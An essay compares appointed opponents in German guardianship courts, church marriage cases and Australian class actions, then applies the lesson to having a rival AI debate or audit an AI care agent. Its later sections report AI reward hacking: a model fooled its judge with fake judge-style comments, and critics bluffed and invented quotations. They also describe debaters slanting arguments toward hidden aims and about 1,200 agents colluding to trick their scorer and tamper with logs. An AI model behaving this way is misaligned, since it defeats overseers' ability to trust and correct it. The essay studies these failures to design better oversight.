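German law has required a judge's approval for lasting restraint in care homes since 1992. The judge normally had a doctor's certificate, an application from the resident's guardian and a report from a Verfahrenspfleger, the person appointed to represent the resident in the proceedings. Kirsch, Wassermann and colleagues (2011), in *Werdenfelser Weg*, found that all three often relied on one senior nurse's observations. Many Verfahrenspfleger were lawyers who knew little about nursing, and some made their recommendation from the file. Wassermann, who worked for the district's guardianship authority, wrote that they had often served only as an alibi.

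Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the nurse's account is seriously wrong in 10 of 100 applications. A doctor, a guardian and an advocate who all rely on it will sign all 10, and so would three more people who read the same file. If the advocate visits the person instead and notices half of the errors, 5 remain.

The homes had a strong reason to ask for restraint. If an unrestrained resident fell, her health insurer might try to recover the cost of treatment from the home. The home could ask a court to approve bed rails but not to approve leaving them down, as Hamann points out in *Der Verfahrenspfleger in Betreuungssachen in Theorie und Praxis* (2019), so applying felt safer. Kirsch, one of the district's guardianship judges, admitted that the courts had handled these applications in bulk and confirmed them with standard phrases. He and Wassermann later put the usual approval rate at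 95% in the Werdenfelser Weg's open letter *Stellungnahme zum Positionspapier des BdB* (about 2013).

### From application to decision

If Mrs Arden lived in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, her guardian would have to apply for the bed rails, because the home has no right to do so. In Jüttner (2015), *Der Werdenfelser Weg*, a guardianship judge from Düren explains that the home wants the order because inspectors ask to see it, while the guardian often doesn't understand the procedure. Jüttner advises homes to fill in the form and get the guardian to sign it. This saves time, but the guardian may contribute only a signature. A doctor must also certify that the rails are necessary, but Jüttner found that most family doctors did not take this very seriously. One in his district always certified a need for three years, although a court can approve restraint for two at most.

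The judge then appoints a Verfahrenspfleger who knows about nursing. Two of the first in Garmisch-Partenkirchen were an experienced nurse and a nursing graduate, and the authorities trained them in the legal rules. They usually visited several times, by day and by night. On a night visit, Mrs Arden's Verfahrenspfleger would meet the carer who knows about the injuries. The Verfahrenspfleger would also ask why Mrs Arden gets up, and would talk to the day staff and any relatives.

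Over the next few weeks, the home tries alternatives. The founders' list includes low beds, sensor mats, strength and balance training, and a "night café" for residents who don't sleep. The low bed suited Mrs Arden, but Jüttner considers it a restraint too if staff lower it so far that she cannot get out, so her advocate would have to watch her try to get out of it.

The Verfahrenspfleger then sends the judge a recommendation. The judge must still see Mrs Arden in person, normally with the Verfahrenspfleger present, and can find at this meeting that the recommendation is wrong. Jüttner describes a case in which the Verfahrenspfleger had supported a belt and bed rails, but by the hearing the resident had recovered and could walk safely at night. The court sends out its decision about two weeks after the hearing. Mrs Arden, her guardian, the Verfahrenspfleger and the head of the home each have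 a month to appeal.

If the judge refuses to approve the rails, the judge explains in detail in the decision why the risk of a fall is acceptable. The home can show this to the insurer if Mrs Arden later falls, so a refusal gives it the protection it had hoped to get from the rails. The Verfahrenspfleger can therefore remove the home's reason for wanting the restraint, where an ordinary opponent would try to defeat the home. Staff may then become more willing to say what happens at night.

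Kirsch and colleagues also report that in rare cases a Verfahrenspfleger discovered during a visit that someone had given the court false information about a restraint. An advocate who worked only from the file could hardly have found this out. They don't say how often it happened or who was responsible.

### Did restraint fall?

Kirsch and colleagues say that new applications in the district fell to a fraction of their earlier number within weeks, and that by 2011 hardly any long-term approvals remained. The managers of one care home reported no court orders for restraint there since 2009. These are the participants' own accounts, without yearly counts. Judges elsewhere told Kirsch and Wassermann that applications had fallen by 25%, 50%, 66% or 70%, with larger falls where the scheme had run longer. Judges with disappointing results may have been less likely to report them.

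In Munich, where the court adopted the scheme in late 2011, a judge told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that both applications and approvals were falling. The city had 17 specialised Verfahrenspfleger for about 100 homes in and around it. But according to an invitation to the launch, also titled *Werdenfelser Weg*, Munich already used clearly less restraint than the rest of Germany, so its homes may have been unusually ready to change.

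Approvals of restraint across Germany rose sharply until 2010 and then fell markedly, according to Universität Leipzig's *Dokumentation des ersten Netzwerktreffens zur Reduktion und Reflexion freiheitseinschränkender Maßnahmen in Sachsen*. In 2022, courts received 29,651 applications, approved 23,720 (80%) and refused 1,337 (4.5%). Most of the others probably never reached a decision, because the restraint was no longer needed or the court could not have approved it. These figures count proceedings rather than people. National data are missing for 2017 to 2019, and up to four states are missing in each of the following three years.

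The Leipzig researchers attribute the fall to stricter requirements from the Federal Constitutional Court in 2011 and 2018, less restraint in care homes and greater awareness of residents' rights. The 2018 ruling cannot have started the decline, because it came eight years after the peak. The Werdenfelser Weg cannot have done much to start it either, because only a few districts had adopted it by early 2011. It may have contributed later, when several hundred judges were using it, according to Kirsch and Wassermann. In Garmisch-Partenkirchen itself, however, applications reportedly fell in 2007, while the national number was still rising and before either ruling. This is the best evidence that the scheme made a difference there, but it is weak without local counts.

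Applications might also fall because homes restrain people without applying to a court. Rohrmann (2017), in *Fragen für die Anhörung „Wohltätiger Zwang“ in der Pflege und Betreuung*, told the German Ethics Council that the approval figures were sound but that a great deal of restraint probably never reached a court. Loer (2017), in *Anhörung "Wohltätiger Zwang" in der Psychiatrie*, was more sceptical of court statistics in general but also thought the approval counts fairly reliable. Figures from the health insurers' medical service, which inspects care homes, suggest that restraint became rarer. The Leipzig researchers cite rates of 20% from its 2013 report, 12.5% from 2015, 8.9% from 2018 and 5.6% from 2021.

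Care homes can reduce restraint without a change in court procedure. Sascha Köpke and colleagues showed this in a randomised trial in 36 German nursing homes, published in *JAMA* in 2012. In the homes where they introduced a guideline and trained the staff, the share of restrained residents fell from 31.5% to 22.6% in six months. In the comparison homes, it fell from 30.6% to 29.1%.

The founders cite no such trial of the Werdenfelser Weg. A professor of nursing research was following its introduction in Witten, but a study of one court could not separate the scheme's effect from the national decline. In a better test, courts would have adopted the scheme in random order, and researchers would have counted restrained residents and serious falls in every district. Courts that have already adopted it can no longer take part in such a test, but Hamann reports that the scheme was still uncommon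 in Saxony in 2019.

### People treated as silent

The BdB, an association of professional guardians, objected that the Werdenfelser Weg treated the people concerned as silent victims of restraint and left the people who ought to matter most out of the process. It also accused the scheme of propping up a guardianship system without professional standards, and suggested spending the money on training and advice for guardians.

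In the Werdenfelser Weg reply, Kirsch and Wassermann accepted the description of silent victims and wrote that the law requires an advocate precisely because many of these people cannot speak for themselves. They suspected that the people the BdB considered missing were really the guardians. All three Verfahrenspfleger then working in Garmisch-Partenkirchen were professional guardians, and the guardian still made the first decision, since no case could begin without an application. Kirsch and Wassermann read the fall in applications as a sign that guardians and nurses were now finding alternatives on their own.

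This answers the complaint about guardians well, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about silence. Kirsch and colleagues hoped that soon nobody in the district would live under lasting restraint against their "recognisable will". Mrs Arden shows her will by climbing over the rails, but a resident who lies still behind them shows no such will, and her advocate could spend weeks talking to staff and relatives without learning much about her. The advocate would have to lower the rails for a while and watch what she does.

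The reply also shows a limit of the scheme. The court appoints no Verfahrenspfleger when a home and a guardian avoid restraint without going to court. That is a success if they have found a good alternative, but nobody independent checks whether they have.

### Spouses who agree and settlements that suit everyone

The Catholic Church created an appointed opponent much earlier. A spouse can ask a church court to declare that a marriage was never valid, and both spouses may want this so that they can remarry. In *Dei miseratione* (1741), Pope Benedict XIV responded to careless judges and to spouses who colluded or did not contest the case. He required every diocese to have a *defender of the bond*, who had to argue that the marriage was valid. Proceedings without one were void. If the court declared the marriage invalid, the defender had to appeal, and the spouses could not remarry until a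 second court agreed.

The defender represents the marriage rather than a person, but canon law still obliges him or her to put forward every reasonable argument against declaring it invalid. In 1944 Pius XII explained that defenders didn't have to invent arguments and could report, after carefully studying a case, that there was no reasonable objection. Pope Francis abolished the compulsory second judgment in 2015, though the defender may still appeal.

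Australian courts face a similar problem in class actions, where one person sues on behalf of a large group. When the two sides settle, the defendant wants the case to end and the group's lawyers want to be paid. Most group members have taken no part and may not know what a fair settlement would be. A judge must approve the settlement and may appoint a *contradictor*, usually an independent barrister, to argue against it or against the lawyers' fees.

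A contradictor helped expose a fraud in the litigation over Banksia Securities, a finance company in Victoria that collapsed in 2012. A judge approved a settlement of A$64 million in 2018. Wendy Botsman, one of the investors, appealed, and the Court of Appeal ordered a new examination of the legal fees and the litigation funder's commission. There, the contradictor accused the investors' own lawyers of serious misconduct. In *Bolitho v Banksia Securities (No 18)* (2021), the Supreme Court of Victoria found that lawyers and the funder had taken part in a fraudulent scheme, and ordered them to pay A$11.7 million in damages. The contradictor could show far more than Botsman could have shown alone, but became involved only because she had appealed, which Mrs Arden could not have done.

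### What makes an appointed opponent work

The three designs differ in ways that matter for exposing neglect:

| | Verfahrenspfleger in the Werdenfelser Weg | Defender of the bond | Contradictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must oppose? | No, may support the restraint | Yes, with every reasonable argument | As the court directs |
| Expertise | Nursing and guardianship law | Church law | Law, especially class actions |
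| Direct access | Visits the person and the staff | May attend when the court questions spouses and witnesses | Mostly through documents |
| Who appoints | The judge | The bishop | The judge |

A fixed duty to oppose makes idleness easier to see, because a judge who receives nothing from a defender of the bond knows that part of the job has not been done. The Verfahrenspfleger has a less specific duty. A leaflet from the Amtsgericht Nürnberg, a court that uses the Werdenfelser Weg, says that she represents the person but should work towards a shared assessment with everyone involved. Kirsch and colleagues report that this succeeded in nearly all cases. Agreement is valuable because the staff have to carry out the alternative every night. But a Verfahrenspfleger who visited nobody and agreed with the home could also report a shared assessment.

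Judges may stop listening to someone who must always object. Pius XII's rule suggests a compromise in which the Verfahrenspfleger could support bed rails only after naming the least restrictive alternative, saying when the home tried it and explaining why it failed. The judge could check each point with the night staff. The compromise would also fit the Verfahrenspfleger's duty to follow the person's presumed wishes, because few people would want rails if a low bed worked as well.

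An opponent with expertise can suggest alternatives the home has not considered. Hamann observes that a lawyer may spot a loose carpet or an uneven floor but will often not know which equipment prevents injuries. A nurse can also tell whether staff gave an alternative a fair trial. But she may share their habits, and if she has put up bed rails for twenty years, she may object to them less than a stranger would.

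Direct access to the person matters more than expertise, because a nurse who reads only the file depends on the same account as everyone else. She needs to be able to visit at night, speak to junior staff alone and see the home's records. The contradictor in the Banksia case could work from documents because the misconduct concerned bills and fees, but Mrs Arden's injuries might not appear in any document the home sends to the court.

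The opponent also needs to be independent of the people who agree. In Garmisch-Partenkirchen, the authorities that ran the scheme selected and trained the Verfahrenspfleger, and judges appointed them. The hope of further appointments probably encouraged the Verfahrenspfleger to oppose restraint, because these judges wanted less of it. Under a judge who wanted quick approvals, the same hope would encourage them to agree to restraint.

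It could also make an advocate too eager to get the rails removed. If Mrs Arden had a history of serious falls, somebody would need to say so. The home would normally do this, but it has less reason to insist once a refusal protects it from the insurer. When the appointed opponent is good, someone must therefore check the case on the other side, and in Germany the judge does this.

### How opposition becomes routine

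The lawyers whom the nurses replaced in Garmisch-Partenkirchen had also been appointed to protect the residents, but by 2007 they were part of the routine that approved restraint. In 1988 Pope John Paul II warned judges of the Roman Rota, the Church's main appeal court for marriage cases, that the defender of the bond could similarly become a formality.

Hamann describes how this happens in guardianship cases generally. German courts made 129,491 Verfahrenspfleger appointments in 2010 and 129,676 in 2016. Many courts treat them as "pre-checkers", who examine a contract or a proposed investment before the judge approves it. One court official appointed a Verfahrenspfleger to find out whether a father was really saving the cash he withdrew from his disabled son's account. The advocates tend to consider their work finished once they have sent in their report, and they rarely appeal. In some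 kinds of case, courts often hear the person or appoint a Verfahrenspfleger, but not both. Hamann's account of these practices is based on what she saw in the courts rather than on a survey, so it does not show how common they are.

She thinks the Werdenfelser Weg goes beyond the statute, because a Verfahrenspfleger who advises both the home and the court acts more like an expert witness than the person's advocate, but she praises its practical value. Her distinction matters for neglect, since a judge who regards the Verfahrenspfleger as a neutral expert is less likely to ask what she left out. Jüttner calls the Verfahrenspfleger the main actor in the scheme and says judges usually follow her recommendation for or against restraint. Following it is reasonable if the Verfahrenspfleger has visited Mrs Arden four times. But if the visits become shorter over the years, the judge's decisions will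 get worse and nothing in the file will show why.

Courts also differ on whether a Verfahrenspfleger must have nursing training. A court could adopt the scheme's name but keep appointing the same lawyers. To detect this, it could record how often each Verfahrenspfleger visited at night and proposed an alternative, and how often the home tried it. A low number of objections would not prove neglect, because when the scheme works well, only the hardest cases reach the court.

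The judge's own hearing can become a formality too. Jüttner describes a judge in Baden-Württemberg who approved restraint in almost 50 cases without seeing the people concerned, and invented the records of the hearings. He went to prison for three years. The fraud was discovered because two of the people had died before the dates on which he claimed to have met them. Any Verfahrenspfleger in those cases should have received an invitation to the hearing, and could have asked why none had come.

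## Setting a rival AI advocate against an AI agent

A court that appoints nurses to challenge the use of bed rails has to find them, pay them and send them out at night. A rival AI advocate would probably cost much less and could read every resident's records every day, so a local authority might use one where it could not afford a nurse.

Imagine that Mrs Arden's local authority has put an AI agent in charge of managing her care. The agent reads her records, messages the staff, orders equipment and can object to any restraint. One official oversees her agent and those of 999 other residents. The agent accepts the bed rails after reading the falls assessment and never asks the night carer about them. The authority then adds a second AI, the rival, and tells it to argue that the agent is failing Mrs Arden. The official reads both sides and decides whether to send someone to check in person.

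### How debate works

AI researchers call this kind of contest *debate*. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
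4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so neither profits from helping its opponent.

If the official asks whether Mrs Arden needs the rails, the agent may answer that she fell twice before she had them. The rival may reply that the home never tried a low bed. The agent can then cite the assessor's finding that a low bed would be unsuitable, and the rival can point out that the assessor was thinking of an older type of bed. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the official's mind.

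Debate depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything else the judge might learn, while an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. If the assumption holds, both systems do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues did not claim that it always holds, and said researchers would have to test it in each setting.

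The theory is attractive because a short debate can settle a question that would take the judge too long to investigate. Suppose the agent claims that Mrs Arden spent 1,000 hours behind the rails last year, when the home's log shows 2,500. The official has no time to add up 365 daily entries, but the rival can make the agent give a total for each half of the year. If the two totals add up to 1,000, at least one must be false, so the rival picks a false one and asks the agent to split that period in the same way. After at most nine splits, the agent and the rival disagree about a single day, and the official checks that day's entry.

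Irving and colleagues used the same method to show how a judge could check a count of prime numbers. They also described the advantage of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with limited time can check a single system's answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once supplied. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can judge answers to problems in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is probably much larger. They called this an analogy, since neither people nor AI systems perform perfectly.

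The method fails if the log is wrong. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. If a tired carer wrote "rails down" on a night when they were up, the rival may lead the official to that entry and lose the debate.

In their first experiment, two AI players saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a simple image-recognition program, could not see. One player had to tell the truth and the other had to lie, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels revealed in a debate. Most of the lies that worked were false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink.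 An overseer looking for neglect also needs evidence of what was not done, such as a night when nobody checked on Mrs Arden.

Irving and colleagues mainly intended debate for training. Once an agent has learned to give answers that survive a debate, it can answer without an opponent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and others, sets out four conditions that must hold for such training to make an AI research agent safe. The agent must have become good at debate, being good at debate must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and its work must tolerate some errors. The last condition is difficult to meet in a care home, where one error may mean a broken hip. A rival that keeps checking the agent after training is therefore worth considering, even if debate has made the agent more honest.

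### Experiments with human and AI judges

In early experiments, very short debates did not significantly help judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results with longer debates about a text that only the debaters could read. Studies in 2024 found that the benefit shrank when nothing was hidden from the judge.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. Their 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of the scientific consensus, assessed claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked. In debates, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false. In *consultancy*, the usual comparison for debate, a single copy argued for one answer and the judge questioned it. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates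 and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger study of 507 people. Participants answered questions about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

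These figures may overstate the benefit of debate. The people who read debates started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point difference in final accuracy between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. Still, both studies point in the same direction, and Carro and colleagues got a better result by combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

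An authority with 1,000 residents might prefer to let another AI do the judging. Carro and colleagues tested this too, using judges that were weaker than the debaters:

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
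| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and most of these models could probably answer the questions already. No model's training covers what happens in Mrs Arden's room at night, so a debate about her care could give an AI judge more new information than a debate about science did. But it could also mislead a weak judge more easily, because the judge could not check the debaters' claims against its training.

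*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps AI judges. A stronger model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic read the solution before the judge decided and could agree or disagree with it. The critic improved the judging in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models and made no difference in the other two.

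Adding a critic helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing where it didn't help, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. The judge summarised the criticism as if it were testimony, much as a busy court might do with a Verfahrenspfleger's report.

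Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rebuttals. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser did not give the same benefit. An authority could therefore ask the rival for one short criticism of each care plan and use the money saved to check the rival's claims.

### When the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer

How good debate looks depends partly on the quality of the lone adviser it is compared with. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the experiments in which debate beat consultancy, the lone-adviser setup, made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. It would be strange to employ an adviser that had to mislead the judge so often.

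In Rahman and colleagues' results, judges were correct in about 84% of sessions when the adviser had the right answer, compared with 70% after debates. When the adviser had the wrong answer, they were correct in only 37%. If an adviser were wrong in 30% of cases, judges would do about equally well with consultancy and debate. With a more reliable adviser, they would do better with consultancy.

An official with a good agent might conclude that she doesn't need a rival. But average accuracy is a poor guide when neglect is rare. Suppose that the agents neglect 50 of the 1,000 residents and always claim that the care is fine. If the official were as accurate as Rahman's judges, and debate worked equally well whichever side was right, she would get these results:

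| | Agent alone | Agent and rival |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected residents she identifies, out of 50 | 19 | 35 |
| Other residents she wrongly thinks neglected, out of 950 | 153 | 284 |

With the rival, she finds 16 more neglected people but gets 131 more false alarms. That trade is well worth making if a false alarm means a telephone call to the home, but it may not be if it means taking an agent off the case and starting again. The table shows the kind of choice she faces but does not predict her results, because care is very different from claims about COVID-19.

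Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison, in which the adviser argued for its own answer. Debate still helped in three of five pairings, so its advantage does not come only from being compared with advisers who are forced to mislead people. In those pairings, it helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers, the same error that a neglectful agent makes more likely.

### Neglect as a question nobody asked

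In all these experiments, a researcher chose the question before the argument began. Rahman's and Carro's judges also knew both possible answers, and each answer had an advocate in the debates. Mrs Arden's problem is that nobody has asked what happens to her at night. If the official asks whether the rails have reduced her falls, both systems may truthfully say yes.

The assumption about lying doesn't help much either. An agent that has never asked about the nights is ignorant rather than dishonest, so it has no false story to keep consistent. It can truthfully say that the records show no problem.

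A rival AI told to argue that the agent is failing Mrs Arden can at least choose its own question, unlike the debaters in the experiments. It might first ask who has seen her at night. But to do so, it must notice that something is missing from records that look complete, and AI models have been surprisingly bad at this.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text removed from a document when they also had the original. They did poorly, and worse when less was missing, but they were good at spotting added text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI judges of AI-written clinical notes. One judge passed a note after reading it as a whole, while a procedure that checked each fact separately found a missing fact. The study cites other research in which doctors caught omissions about as often as errors, so human reviewers may have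 less of this problem.

These tests come closer to neglect than the debate experiments do, but they are still easier than Mrs Arden's case, where the rival has no original version of her care, with somebody speaking to the night carer, to compare with what happened. A better test would delete the night entries from some residents' records, leave others intact and count how often the rival asks about the nights. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found no public collection of clinical notes in which a particular fact was known to be missing, so researchers would have to make their own.

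Models did much better in *AbsenceBench* when a placeholder marked each gap, so it might help if the home's forms had a box for every night check, every alternative to restraint and every conversation with night staff. The rival could then notice an empty box and cite it. But somebody has to think of each box in advance, and a carer in a hurry may fill it in without checking on anyone.

The rival advocate must also be able to ask for information the home never wrote down. As with the nurses in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, access may matter more than expertise. An AI can message the night carer during her shift, but she may be reluctant to tell a program run by the authority that her employer's bed rails have hurt a resident.

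### A rival that is rewarded for winning

AI developers often train a system by rewarding it for certain results. If they reward the rival whenever the official agrees with it, the rival has a reason to search for evidence, as the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model do. It also has a reason to find fault with an agent that has done nothing wrong.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed both effects at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by writing comments that seemed to come from the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic also argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%.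 A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed almost half the gap.

But in early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms, and it won nearly every time because the judge favored longer ones. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues worried that it left too little room to explain a subtle error. The critic also bluffed and made up quotations when the judge was particularly weak. The judge did better when the first model could reply. Elasky and colleagues got a different result with rebuttals, perhaps because their critics had not been trained to win.

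Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, but these critics still learned to nitpick because they were rewarded for winning. A rival advocate for Mrs Arden might similarly object to the wording of her care plan every week, whatever its instructions, and the official would soon stop reading its objections.

The obvious alternative is to let the rival agree with the agent when it sees nothing wrong. Irving and colleagues considered it an advantage of debate that neither system has to defend a position it thinks is false. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study had this freedom and seldom invented objections. Their mistakes were mostly approving wrong answers, which is more dangerous when the critic is an agent's only opponent than when it is a mathematics tutor.

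A better reward would depend on what an inspector finds. The rival could gain one point for each failing the inspector confirms and lose a quarter of a point for each false allegation. It would then expect to gain by objecting whenever it thought the chance of a real failing was above 20%. The authority could raise the penalty if there were too many false alarms, or lower it if the rival missed serious problems. Inspecting only a random tenth of the allegations would leave the threshold at 20%, because it would reduce expected gains and losses equally. The rival would have less reason to impress the official, but the reward would depend on the quality of the inspections. If an inspector never visited at night, the rival could lose points for correctly reporting a failing that happens only then.

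### Two systems with the same blind spot

The agent and the rival may also miss the same problems. If the agent overlooks a serious problem in 10 of 100 cases, and a rival with unrelated weaknesses overlooks one in ten of those, one problem remains hidden. If the rival shares the agent's weakness in six of the ten cases, at least six problems remain hidden, and the official may be more confident that nothing is wrong in those cases because two systems have checked them.

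AI models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They agreed more if they came from the same developer, used the same underlying design or were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A more capable rival may therefore catch more failings overall but be less help with the ones a capable agent misses.

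This makes it risky to use two copies of one model, as most of the debate experiments did. Both copies may read "settled overnight" as good news, when an experienced nurse would ask whether staff had sedated Mrs Arden. Buying the rival from another company should help, but perhaps not enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with AI systems built to make assessments, and found that the two kinds tended to go wrong in the same places, even when they came from different companies. It covered only two of the purpose-built systems and could not establish whether the cause was similar training or something else, such as unclear marking instructions.

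Adding more AI judges is not a simple solution either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that if eight of ten judges agree but three of those eight have the same blind spot, the eight votes are weaker evidence than eight independent ones. It proposes giving less weight to judges that tend to make the same errors, though no fixed rule it tested worked best in every situation.

Carro and colleagues found that discussion could make such panels worse. When all the judges were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority. In mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come only from using different models.

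A rival AI that shares none of the agent's weaknesses may still rely on the same incomplete file, much as doctors, guardians and advocates in Garmisch-Partenkirchen often relied on one nurse's account. Giving the rival a different source of information, such as a motion sensor or a call to a relative, could do more than using a different model to keep the two from making the same mistakes.

### Rivals that work together

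Debate assumes that the two systems remain opponents. In principle they should, because whatever one gains the other loses, and Irving and colleagues argued that remembering past debates would not change this. But the argument holds only if each system's sole goal is to win the debate.

An incident in July 2026 gives some reason for caution. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's AI agents had come to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating through an unsanctioned channel. They worked together for days to trick the program that scored them, and some of their efforts included trying to tamper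 with logs.

The incident shows that an operator cannot assume its AI systems are isolated just because it meant them to be. It doesn't show that a rival would protect a neglectful agent, because those agents were not opponents and nobody had rewarded one for exposing another. If Mrs Arden's authority scored both systems on how quickly they close cases, for example, both would benefit if the rival made a weak objection and the agent answered it at once. To the official, this would look like a proper debate.

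The authority could make such cooperation harder by having separate companies run the two systems, letting them communicate only where the official can read the messages, and giving the rival its own copy of the home's records, which the agent cannot change. It should also avoid giving them a shared target. Human lawyers can cooperate too, as the Maryland guardianship files suggest, but AI systems could do so on far more cases in much less time.

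### Persuading the official

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems changed people's minds more than skilled human persuaders did, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The human experts could choose their issues, prepare in advance and win a £1,000 bonus. In one experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

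This strengthens the case for a rival AI advocate. If Mrs Arden's daughter tells the official that the rails are hurting her mother, she will be arguing against an agent that can answer every point in seconds and quote three years of records. An AI on her side would make the contest more even. But a persuasive rival could as easily talk the official out of a sensible care plan. The experiments measured how well the AI persuaded people, not whether it left them better informed.

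The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Short length limits on both systems, like those on Carro's debaters and Kenton's critics, should therefore help the official as well as the people arguing with the systems. The official could also require every factual claim to link to a dated entry in the records or to a named member of staff. This would expose invented quotations but not a misleading selection of real ones.

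Holland, Zhu and Xue analysed that last problem mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). In their model, a debater tries to win while also pursuing a hidden aim. There are often many accurate ways to win, so it can choose the one that best serves the hidden aim. A small slant in each statement barely affects its chance of winning, but the information these slants convey can add up over many rounds. Mrs Arden's agent might win a debate about falls honestly but also mention her good appetite and cheerful afternoons, leaving the official feeling no need to ask about the nights.

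Holland and colleagues suggest checking for a consistent slant across rounds, which makes more work for the judge. The official can avoid some of this work by ending the debate sooner. Once the rival has alleged that Mrs Arden climbs over the rails, the official will learn more by phoning the night carer than by hearing another round of argument.

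## Putting an AI agent under judge-led inquiry

An official who phones the night carer has begun her own inquiry. She could also ask Mrs Arden's agent why it accepted the bed rails, but these two kinds of questioning give her very different powers.

If she questions the agent, she gets only the information it has and reports. This is consultancy, and she is like a judge who relies on one guardian's report. In an *audit*, she searches the agent's messages, the payments and the home's care records herself, and sends someone to see how Mrs Arden is. An audit can turn up facts that the agent never had, so only an audit gives her powers like those of an inquisitorial court.

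### Questioning a single adviser

People who question an AI adviser often end up trusting it too much. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies using *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. Participants knew that the adviser was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model's own answers were right for three of the four questions (75%), so participants would have done better to copy them.

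Participants did catch some of the model's mistakes. Its own answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them still got that question right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. But an agent that has copied Mrs Arden's care plan may never contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues similarly warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that is consistently mistaken or good at deceiving people.

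Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference overall, but these participants were right more often than the others when the model's own answer was wrong. Those cases matter most to an official looking for neglect. She could tell the agent to make the best case for removing the rails before it explains why they should stay. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to compare the groups on the model's wrong answers, so somebody should repeat the comparison before an authority relies on it.

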